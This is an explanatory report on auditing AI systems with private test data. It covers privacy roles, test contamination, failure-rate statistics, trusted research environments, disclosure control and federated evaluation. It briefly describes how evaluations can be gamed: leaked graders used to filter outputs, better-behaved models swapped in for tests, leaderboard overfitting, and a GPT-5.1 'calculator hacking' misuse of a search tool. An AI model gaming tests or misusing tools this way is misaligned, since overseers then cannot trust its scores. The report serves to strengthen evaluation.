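# Independent safety evaluation of AI systems on private test data

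## What is the problem of testing an AI system on private data?

In an independent safety evaluation, someone other than the developer tests an AI system to find out how often and in what ways it goes wrong. Much of the data that would make such a test realistic is private. Hospitals may not hand out patient records, chatbot companies may not publish what their users type, and people who write test questions often refuse to show them to the companies whose systems they test. The evaluator therefore has to measure failures on data that at least one of the parties is not allowed to see.

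Testing an AI system on private data involves three roles. The auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the system and reports on it. The model owner is the company or institution that controls the system. The data holder controls the private test data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from an organisation that builds privacy software, treats these as separate parties. However, one organisation often fills two of the roles, which changes who has to trust whom.

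Suppose a company sells a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images, and an auditor wants to know how many it misses. A third organisation, a hospital, holds the images, and neither the company nor the auditor has any right to them. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that makes AI benchmarks (standard tests), runs a platform called MedPerf for medical cases like this. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the private data on MedPerf never leave the institution that holds them.

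A chatbot company owns the model and also holds its users' conversations. OpenAI uses recent conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that outside evaluators generally cannot access this evidence. The conversations are the best record of how the system fails, and the auditor has neither them nor the system.

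The private data can also belong to the auditor, who must keep it from the model owner. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts about violent crime, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons and nine other hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Developers use one set for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other, official set confidential and uses it for grading.

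### Two reasons for secrecy

Scans and conversations are secret because they describe people, and some commercial records because they describe a business. The harm comes from disclosing them. A leaked scan harms the patient even if no one tests a model on it, and it matters little whether the leak came through the auditor or the model owner.

Test prompts usually contain no personal information. The people who write them keep them private because a test item can lose its value once the model owner has seen it, or because the item is itself dangerous. For example, a question that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain part of the instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that evaluators publish example questions with hazardous details removed (such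 as the name of the virus) and reserve private datasets for the few parties who need them. Those parties include the model's developer, so this approach works for items that are only dangerous, which can be shared securely, but not for items that the developer must not see before the test.

A test item is contaminated when it or its answer ends up in a model's training data, and the model then scores better than it should. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories. OpenAI had one model try to get three others, built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal test content. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

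A large part of a test can leak to a model before it is tested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case down to a typo. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, in this way. Marking every leaked item wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items unaided.

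In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure to a test it takes to raise a model's score. They trained small models from scratch, the largest with 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies and jumped to the ceiling at about 100. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the test and learned next to no mathematics from it. The implications for frontier models are unclear, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, but additional fresh text diluted the effect.

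Publishing a test does not always make it unreliable. *GIM* (2026) reports results for 47 model configurations on a benchmark with a public and a private part. The two parts gave nearly the same ability estimates, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as inflated on the public part.

These are all tests of ability. In a safety test, contamination would presumably lower the failure rate, because a model that had trained on the auditor's harmful requests could learn to refuse those exact requests and still comply when a user phrased them differently. Ghosh and colleagues also hide which models grade the answers, because an owner who had the grader could filter its chatbot's replies through it and get a perfect score even if the system was imperfect.

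### What each side fears

The auditor wants access to the model, but the model owner wants to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) private, because anyone who copies them has the product. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem and define it using sets.

Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator. M's private set, P_M, is the information M holds and wants to keep from E. M's required set, R_M, is the information E holds that M may demand for the evaluation. E's sets, P_E and R_E, are defined in the same way. There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty, meaning that the evaluator may demand something the owner wants to hide, or if P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, meaning the reverse. The problem is mutual if both intersections are non-empty.

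Many things fall in P_M ∩ R_E. Owners want to hide weights, architecture, training data and the details of their safeguards, and evaluators can use nearly all of that. Evaluators also want to know exactly which version of the model they are testing, since an owner could otherwise swap in a better-behaved one for the test. The overlap in the other direction is less obvious. An owner has no real need to read the evaluator's questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets properly. The natural way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

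The owners' fears have some basis. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's output can work out details such as the model's size, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They also think owners could manage most of these risks with technical and legal safeguards that other industries already use. Today, outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, which means they send queries and read the replies, often for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

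Black-box access keeps a model's weights private but exposes the test data to the model's owner. Trask and colleagues point out that the prompts reach the owner's servers in plain text. The owner can promise not to record them, but the auditor has no way to check. Bucknall and colleagues cite the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, where for this reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set and not on the fully private one. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice from Google DeepMind's side as one in which either evaluators handed over their prompts or the company handed over its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

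One reasonable argument for auditors to hide less is that a system's owner can help them test it. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models. But they argue that an owner can give much of this help by granting more access and information, and that independence may be worth having even if auditors must rediscover some things the owner already knew.

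The problem is harder when a third party, such as a hospital, holds the data, because it has reason to distrust the other two. The parties could give everything to an intermediary they all trust, but OpenMined doubts that this scales. It argues that an organisation that knows enough about both healthcare and banking to look after a hospital's and a bank's data probably works in those industries, and so has interests of its own.

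### Failure rates and small samples

An auditor usually wants to know the system's failure rate, which is the share of cases drawn from a stated population in which the system fails by the test's definition. This rate depends on the population as much as on the system. Suppose a program that reads scans misses 2% of tumours in images from new machines and 10% in images from old ones. The same program would miss 2.8% of tumours in a hospital where 90% of the images come from new machines, and 6% in a hospital with an even split.

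For chatbots, the population is what people type, and nobody outside the company knows it well. AILuminate divides its official prompts evenly, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and all of them imitate malicious or vulnerable users of modest skill. Its failure rate is therefore the share of these prompts that draw a bad answer, not an estimate of how many real conversations go wrong. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would be much better at drawing bad answers. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

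Once the population is fixed, sampling error is simple to calculate. If a share p of n randomly drawn cases fail, the standard error of that share, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a system fails 20 of 1,000 cases, the estimated failure rate is 2% with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so it is about 10% after 100 failures and 50% after four.

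The formula assumes that cases are independent and graded correctly. Prompts that a supplier generates from one seed are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. Grading mistakes can also cause more error than sampling does. Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by their automatic grader are the largest source of error in AILuminate.

When no case fails, the standard error formula gives zero, which is wrong. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the proper bound for medical trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, and statisticians call this the rule of three.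 To bound a failure rate at 0.1%, an auditor needs 3,000 cases without a failure.

A small sample with no failures proves very little. In Carter and Woolson's example, seven patients take a drug that often damages hearing, together with a treatment meant to protect it, and none loses any hearing. This shows, with 90% confidence, only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, points out that the rule also applies to each subgroup separately. AILuminate's top grade requires at most 0.1% bad answers, overall or for a single hazard. If a system gives no bad answers to all 12,000 prompts, its overall rate is bounded at 0.025%, well within the limit, but the 1,000 prompts for one hazard bound that hazard's rate only at 0.3%. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease can bound a system's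 error rate on that disease only at 1%, even if the system makes no errors.

### Three kinds of claim

Some audits don't need a precise failure rate. That a system fails at a specific rate is the hardest claim for an audit to support, because it requires the right population, enough cases and a reliable grader.

Showing that one system fails more than another is often easier than measuring how often either fails. AILuminate's four lower grades are based on such a comparison, dividing a system's rate of bad answers by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues observe that their grader marks too many answers as unsafe for both systems, so much of the error cancels. The sample still has to be large enough. If each system is tested on 1,000 separate cases, measured rates of 2% and 3% differ by only about one and a half standard errors. Errors also cancel only when they affect both systems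 alike. Contamination often affects one system more than the other, which is how ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first.

A single confirmed case, from any population, is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. For example, Sheahan and Carroll mention a behavior of GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model used a search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The difficulty is finding such a case. By the rule of three, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 cases. A search that finds no cases never shows that the failure is absent.

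### The routes

An auditor can work inside a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system where approved people analyse confidential records and only checked results are released. Alternatively, the model owner can send the model to one or more sites that hold the data, and each site returns only scores. Both sides can also put their secrets into a secure enclave, a part of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, as Google DeepMind and several outside evaluators did in a 2026 pilot. An auditor who cannot reach the private data can build a synthetic test set of artificial cases that stand in for the real ones. For chatbots, the auditor can also use real conversations made public with the users' consent, or language models that simulate users. An auditor who can get a small private sample can use it to correct an estimate obtained more easily from another source.

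## How does an audit inside a trusted research environment work?

In a trusted research environment, the auditor works on the records where they are held, usually by logging in from a laptop. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) describes the usual restrictions. Staff replace names with codes and supply only the data each project needs. Users cannot reach the internet or copy and paste out of the system. They can normally take out only summaries, such as counts and graphs, after staff have checked them.

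Within those limits, the auditor can open individual records. This is the main advantage over methods that return only scores, because an auditor who sees which cases a model got wrong can often work out why.

### The Five Safes

Many British environments organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics originally developed. The UK government's July 2026 guidance on human genomic data also centres on it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). OpenSAFELY is a platform for analysing NHS records, and its guide *Safe data access* turns the framework into five questions. The right-hand column applies them to an audit.

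| Dimension | Question | In an audit of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Does the project make good use of the data? | The auditor has to show that the test serves the public. |
| Safe people | Do the researchers have the right training, and do they know their duties? | The auditor takes a course and signs a declaration. |
| Safe data | Could someone identify individuals in the data? | Staff remove identifying details before the test. |
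| Safe settings | Do technical controls limit access? | The model has to run on the environment's own computers. |
| Safe outputs | Could the results still reveal something about a person? | Staff check the failure rates before release. |

*Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, treats the framework as a tool for weighing these choices together. For example, a data holder that trusts its users and its computers can leave more detail in the records. Auditors need that detail because the date of a scan or the make of the machine, which a data holder might delete as a precaution, can explain a failure.

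UK Biobank, a research database with about half a million volunteers, shows what can happen when nobody checks outputs. In April 2026 it learned that someone was offering its participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traces three listings to hospital research projects in China. In two of the cases, someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. The platform restricted downloads of participants' records but let users download their results, and no one checked those results for records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform until it could check outputs, at first by hand, and planned an automated system for early 2027. A notice for a December 2026 meeting, University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), still describes the reopening as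 staged. An auditor who depended on the platform would have lost months of work.

### One audit from approval to results

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Mia, a commercial program that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). Kheiron Medical Technologies owned the model. The data came from NHS Grampian, the health service for north-east Scotland, and academics at the University of Aberdeen did the evaluation.

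A research ethics committee approved the study, and so did the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel, which rules on the use of Scottish NHS records. The researchers did not need each woman's consent because they used de-identified data. The Grampian Data Safe Haven, the trusted research environment in this case, typically decides on a request for data within six to eight weeks. (The European Union is writing common rules for such decisions through its European Health Data Space.)

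The next step is to bring the model into the environment. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee runs another Scottish safe haven, and its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes the process there. Staff ask for a licence that covers the intended use and scan the files for malware. They also need evidence that the model was trained only on data that HIC may host, and they may ask for evidence that the model has no records embedded in it. An outside auditor may struggle to supply this evidence because owners often keep their training data secret. Even the owner might find it difficult for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

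In Grampian, Kheiron's staff ran Mia on a platform connected to the safe haven, without access to the women's diagnoses. Mia gave each woman a score between 0 and 1. The academics then linked the scores to the diagnoses inside the safe haven, which Kheiron could not enter, so Kheiron could not adjust the scores to fit the diagnoses.

Kheiron had also fixed a threshold in advance. If a woman scored 0.1117 or more, Mia recommended recalling her for further examination. The test covered three years of routine screening, except for the 3.9% of cases that Kheiron's manual excludes. That left 55,916 screens, including 450 in which ordinary screening had found cancer. Mia flagged 97.3% of those cancers, but it would have recalled 47.7% of all the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

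Mia ranked the women well. Given one woman with a cancer that screening had found and one without, it would have scored the woman with cancer higher about 95% of the time. But its threshold was wrong for Grampian's machines, and no one had evaluated Mia on that model of machine before.

### Finding out why the model failed

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 screens from which to choose a better threshold. At the company's first choice, 0.2938, Mia's recall rate jumped on different dates for different machines. The researchers looked at the image headers, the technical data stored with each mammogram, and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia had recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% after them. The recall rate of the first doctor to read each mammogram changed much less, from between 3.8%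 and 6.9% a month before to between 2.5% and 7.9% after.

An auditor who had received only a total from Grampian would have known that Mia recalled too many women, but not why. The total would also have combined two quite different rates without accurately describing either.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each version of the machines' software. On 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and found 277 of 303 cancers, or 91.4%. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261, or 86.1%.

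Mia's failure rate on cancers depends on whether it includes interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Mia missed 26 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, or 8.6%. The same group of women had another 138 interval cancers, and Mia would have flagged 47 of them. Counting both kinds, it missed 117 of 441, or 26.5%. The higher figure is a harsh standard because many interval cancers had left no visible sign on the mammogram, but the lower figure leaves out every cancer that the screening service had missed.

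The test was not fully independent. Two of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, and one of them set the new thresholds. Kheiron had the least influence over the recall rate of 47.7%, because it had committed to a threshold and could not see the diagnoses. The 13.0% figure came after Kheiron had tuned the system on local data, which is closer to how a hospital would use it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a later live trial in Grampian, where a newer version of Mia used thresholds tuned on past data from the same screening service. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* reports that AI helped detect 11 additional cancers in that trial, an increase of 10.4%.

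Results like these go out of date. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that discusses the Grampian test, points out that a screening programme buys one version of a system, calibrated for particular hardware, and that both will change during the contract. An audit therefore needs to record the software versions of both the machines and the model.

Access to records is not always enough to explain a failure. In *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) tested another breast cancer program on mammograms from 26,000 women at two English screening centres, 526 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. They asked the vendor for a score for each woman and the location of anything suspicious. The vendor declined, so the program returned only yes or no. It flagged some women whose cancers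 human readers had missed at the time, but without locations the team could not tell whether it had spotted the cancer or something else in the image. The paper does not disclose the program's details or results. Before applying for the data, an auditor would do well to settle what the model will output and what the auditor may publish.

### Models that cannot be installed

Kheiron could run Mia next to the records, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually give outsiders only black-box access to their most capable models, over the internet. A trusted research environment has no internet connection, so an auditor working inside one can't reach these models. Opening a connection would send a patient's record to the company with every test case, and the environment exists to keep those records inside.

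The model's owner could instead install a copy inside the environment, but the weights would then be on someone else's computers, which is what owners most want to avoid. DARE UK recommends that the operators of these environments sign confidentiality agreements when researchers worry about their intellectual property. This might satisfy the maker of a small medical program, but seems unlikely to be enough for a company whose main asset is a single set of weights. A large model also needs more computing power than many of these environments have.

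A data holder could also extend the environment's boundary by approving a private copy of the model that a cloud company runs under contract. The records would then leave the original system, and their safety would depend on the contract and the cloud company's security. Secure enclaves are designed to replace that reliance with hardware protection.

The method therefore suits specialised medical software and open-weight language models, which anyone can download. For instance, an auditor could compare patients' notes with an open-weight model's summaries of them to see what the model left out or made up.

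Some environments refuse even these. UK LLC, which links British population studies to health and other records, used to let researchers bring in pre-trained models with approval. Since May 2026 its policy has barred pre-trained models and model weights "under any circumstances", though it expects to relax this later. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* bars neural networks and language models unless users get exceptional permission, partly because of the computing they need and the work of checking their outputs. It may make an exception for projects that do not need to release the model's outputs or performance statistics, but an audit has little else to release. OpenSAFELY is unusual, though, because its users send in code to run on records they do not see.

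### What a score can reveal

Someone has to check the auditor's results. At OpenSAFELY, researchers first apply disclosure controls to their own results, and trained checkers then review them, according to *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*.

*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) describes how checkers divide results into safe and unsafe statistics. Regression coefficients are normally safe and need little checking, because no one can read an individual's data from them. Frequency tables are unsafe, so a checker has to look at each one. An audit's most useful results are usually frequency tables, such as the number of failures by age group or hospital.

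The simplest danger is a small cell, a table entry that covers very few people. Ritchie and colleagues imagine a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall died of a new Covid variant. Someone who knew her could recognise her and learn how she died. In an audit, reporting a failure often also reveals a diagnosis. If a table shows one missed cancer among the patients of a village clinic, one of those patients had cancer, and the neighbours may know which one.

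A larger count can also reveal who was ill. Suppose an audit reports that a model read the scans of all 12 residents of a care home and wrongly cleared every one. Anyone who sees that result and knows a resident can tell that the resident was ill. Ritchie and colleagues call this class disclosure and note that its importance depends heavily on context.

Two tables that are each safe to release can together reveal private information about a patient. Suppose one table in an audit shows 16 missed cancers among all 300 patients, and a second shows 15 among the 299 who live on the mainland. Anyone who subtracts one count from the other learns that the model missed a cancer in the one patient who lives on an island. Checkers call this differencing. To prevent it, they have to compare each new table with everything the environment has already released, including results from other projects that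 used the same records.

With enough answers, an attacker can reconstruct most of a database, even if each answer is slightly wrong. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim studied a database that holds one secret bit for each of n patients, which might record whether a model missed the patient's cancer. An attacker can ask how many 1s there are in any group of patients, and each answer is off by at most E. They proved that an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4E of the bits.

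The attacker searches for a list of n guesses that fits every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. For the patients whose guess is 1 but whose true bit is 0, the true total is 0, so the database's answer for this group was at most E. Their guesses must add up to within E of that answer, so the total is at most 2E. Each guess is 1, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument shows that at most 2E patients have a guess of 0 and a true bit of 1, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E patients.

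No one can ask about every group, since there are 2ⁿ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are much smaller than √n, asking about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly all the bits with a practical amount of computing. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so changing each answer by a few patients would give little protection against someone who could ask enough questions.

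This attack is unlikely in an ordinary audit, because the audit publishes only a few dozen figures and readers do not choose the groups. It would become a real concern if a data holder let users make unlimited queries about a model's failures in any subgroup.

### When privacy rules hide failures

Many data holders avoid small cells by refusing to release counts below a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10 and a model fails on 6 of 300 patients. The failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.81 percentage points. The checker replaces the 6 with "fewer than 10", so a reader learns only that the measured rate was between 0% and 3%. With sampling error, the true rate could be from about zero to 5%.

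Giving the rate instead of the count doesn't hide the count, because 2.0% of 300 is 6. The checker often has to hide a second number too, because if the audit reports 26 failures overall and 20 among the other patients, anyone can subtract to get the 6.

The rule is a particular problem for safety audits. It lets auditors report frequent failures but not rare ones, and it hides the most in small groups of patients, where a serious problem may have gone unnoticed. Under the rule, a model that never failed looks the same as one that failed nine times. If the data holder has bought or built the model, it has a reason to apply the rule strictly.

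Not every environment has a fixed minimum of 10. The Grampian safe haven evidently did not, since De Vries and colleagues were able to publish that Mia flagged all three of the interval cancers that reviewers judged clearly visible on the earlier mammogram. It is hard to see how anyone could identify three women from that sentence. Ritchie and colleagues describe traditional guidance on disclosure as largely "we know it when we see it", which leaves room for an auditor to argue that a small number is safe to release. The auditor can also merge small groups, or ask to round the rate to the nearest whole percentage point, so that 2% could mean 5, 6 or 7 failures. It is better to agree on such things before the test, when nobody knows who will be embarrassed by the results.

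Differential privacy offers a more exact compromise. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 as a limit on how much any one person's record can affect what comes out. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let A be a procedure that produces a result partly at random. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

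P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, adding or removing one patient makes any result at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The standard way to make a count differentially private is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is 1.41 failures, or 0.47 percentage points on the failure rate among 300 patients.

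At a measured rate of 2%, the added noise (0.47 points) is smaller than the existing sampling error (0.81 points). Together they give a total standard error of √(0.81² + 0.47²) = 0.94 points, about the same as a sample of 224 patients would give without the noise, instead of 300. For one headline figure, the noisy rate is far more informative than a count reported as "fewer than 10".

| Result released for 6 failures among 300 patients | What a reader learns about the failure rate |
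|---|---|
| Exact count | 2%, standard error 0.81 points |
| Count with a minimum of 10 | Measured rate between 0% and 3% |
| Count with Laplace noise at ε = 1 | About 2%, standard error 0.94 points |

In large samples, the noise has almost no effect on precision. With 30,000 patients and the same failure rate, the sampling error is 0.08 points and the noise adds less than 0.005.

Noise becomes a problem when the auditor wants many figures from a small sample, because each figure uses up part of the privacy allowance. If every patient appears in 20 tables and the total ε is to stay at 1, the simplest method gives each table an ε of 0.05. The noise on each count then has a standard deviation of 28 failures, which makes the count useless for a sample of 300 patients. Groups that do not overlap need less noise, since each patient affects only one count and every count can have the full ε of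 1. Even so, in a group of 30 patients, the noise in the failure rate has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the result, so a noisy count cannot reliably distinguish one failure from none, however large the sample. An auditor who finds one alarming case inside the environment can describe the type of failure in general terms, if the checkers agree, but cannot publish the record as proof. Readers must either trust the auditor or rely on someone else with access to confirm the case.

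### Learning a test by taking it repeatedly

Scores can also reveal a test's hidden answers to the model owner. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the owner can submit new versions of its model without limit and see each exact score. By changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls, the owner can learn every answer in 1,001 submissions.

In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe a faster way to cheat. The owner submits random answers many times, keeps each set that scores above 50%, and takes a majority vote among those sets. The vote combines their small advantages over chance. After 200 submissions, it would score about 60% on the 1,000 questions, but it would still score 50% on new ones.

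An honest owner can produce the same effect by accident. If it tries many small changes and keeps the versions that score best, part of the improvement comes from luck on the test cases. In a safety audit, the measured failure rate would fall while the real one stayed the same.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. An auditor can also limit the number of submissions, round the scores, or save some cases for a final test. The Grampian researchers kept two separate sets of screens, one for Kheiron to set its thresholds and one for scoring the result.

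### Rules for releasing trained models

Much of the guidance on AI in trusted research environments is about a different situation, in which a researcher trains a model on the confidential records and wants to take it out. GRAIMATTER, the project that produced DARE UK's recommendations, dealt with this situation. A trained model can have millions of parameters, far too many for a person to check. Ritchie and colleagues add that some types of model, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records. With other types, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person was in the training data, or partly rebuild the data. Even an imperfect copy could be a problem, because a doctor might recognise a scan of an unusual tumour.

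GRAIMATTER recommended that staff attack each model themselves before releasing it. HIC does so with full access to the model's parameters, and its attack software produces a report on the risk that someone could recreate the source data. A later project, SACRO, extended and simplified GRAIMATTER's tools, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guidance page for output checkers. The resulting software for testing models this way is SACRO-ML.

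RELEASE-AI, a more recent framework, covers the whole life of such a project. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) set out 28 statements in six phases, from design to release. They assign each statement to a role, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and say whether that person must, should or could do it. They also sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, so that a low-risk model needs fewer checks. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson developed another framework for the same purpose in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*.

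Most audits don't need this machinery. The owner already has the model, and the copy inside the environment learns nothing from the records if it only makes predictions, so staff can delete it afterwards and release only the scores. The need is less clear when the owner adjusts the model during the test. In Grampian, the calibration produced two thresholds, which can reveal very little about 16,204 screens. If Kheiron had retrained Mia on those screens and taken the new weights away, the safe haven would have had to test the weights for traces of the women's records. The academics would also have needed new cases for any later audit, because Mia would already have learned from these.

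## How does sending the model to the data work, at one site or many?

When an auditor sends a model to someone else's data, the data holder runs it on its own computers, compares the outputs with the correct answers and returns only scores. This makes it easier to test at many hospitals, because none of them has to let an outsider read its patients' files. But the auditor has to take the records, labels and scores largely on trust and, unlike an auditor in a trusted research environment, usually cannot open the records that the model got wrong.

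### Withheld data at one site

An organisation that owns test data can use the same method to keep the data from developers. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software by running developers' submissions on private images. NIST is both the auditor and the data holder, so it can see the records but the model owner cannot.

One NIST test covers one-to-many search, in which software looks for a face in a large collection. The main dataset had 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2020). Another 2.5 million photos came from the internet, and NIST did not count these as truly withheld, presumably because developers could have found them too.

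NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires developers to submit compiled software, which NIST can run but cannot easily read. NIST promises to use the software only for the test and not to pass it on without permission. In return, developers must let NIST publish every result under their names. A developer can withdraw without a record only before NIST receives the software, so it cannot withdraw later to hide a bad score.

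This matters because some of the results are unflattering. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that the accuracy of most of them differed between demographic groups. Such gaps persisted in September 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). A month later, NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to reach a minimum accuracy in a simpler test first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*), so the one-to-many results will provide less information about the weakest new products.

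Developers who never see the test data can fail for trivial reasons, such as an unexpected file format. For its fingerprint test, NIST gives developers similar public images to prepare with, because the Privacy Act protects the real ones.

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition held in 2016 and 2017, kept its training data private as well. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider, supplied 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women, 952 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The organisers used half of the data for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for the final test.

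Participants submitted containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran them behind a firewall. Over seven months, 57 teams submitted 310 models, according to *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*. The organisers scored at most nine submissions per team on the leaderboard, which limited how much a team could learn about the test from repeated attempts.

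Schaffter and colleagues then ran the 20 best models on a second private dataset, from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, which covered 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women. They compared the models by AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a model scores a woman with cancer above a woman without it; 0.5 is no better than chance. They also set the best model's threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as the local radiologists, and counted its false alarms.

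| | Kaiser Permanente Washington | Karolinska Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best model | 0.858 | 0.903 |
| Share of cancers found, by model and radiologists | 85.9% | 83.9% |
| False alarms among women without cancer, model | 33.7% | 18.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer, radiologists | 9.5% | 1.5% |

The model's false alarm rate was nearly twice as high in Washington as in Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model had to find a slightly smaller share of the cancers in Sweden, and Swedish women went longer between screenings, which may have made their cancers easier to detect. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sites. Testing at one site was therefore enough to compare the models, but not to predict their false alarm rates elsewhere.

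No single model beat the radiologists. Combining the eight best models with one radiologist's verdict cut false alarms in Washington from 9.5% to 8%, but a similar combination did not improve on the joint verdict of two radiologists in Sweden.

### MedPerf, step by step

Federated evaluation means testing one model at several sites that keep their own data. MedPerf, the medical platform from MLCommons, organises such tests. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform works.

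1. A committee, which might include regulators, clinicians and patients' representatives, defines the benchmark. It decides which patients to include, how to label their records and how to score the models. It also supplies three containers: one that prepares data, one with an example model and one that computes scores.
2. Each hospital labels its cases and runs the preparation container on them. The container converts the records to a common format, looks for corrupted files and computes summary statistics, which the hospital can agree to share. The committee then decides whether to accept the dataset.
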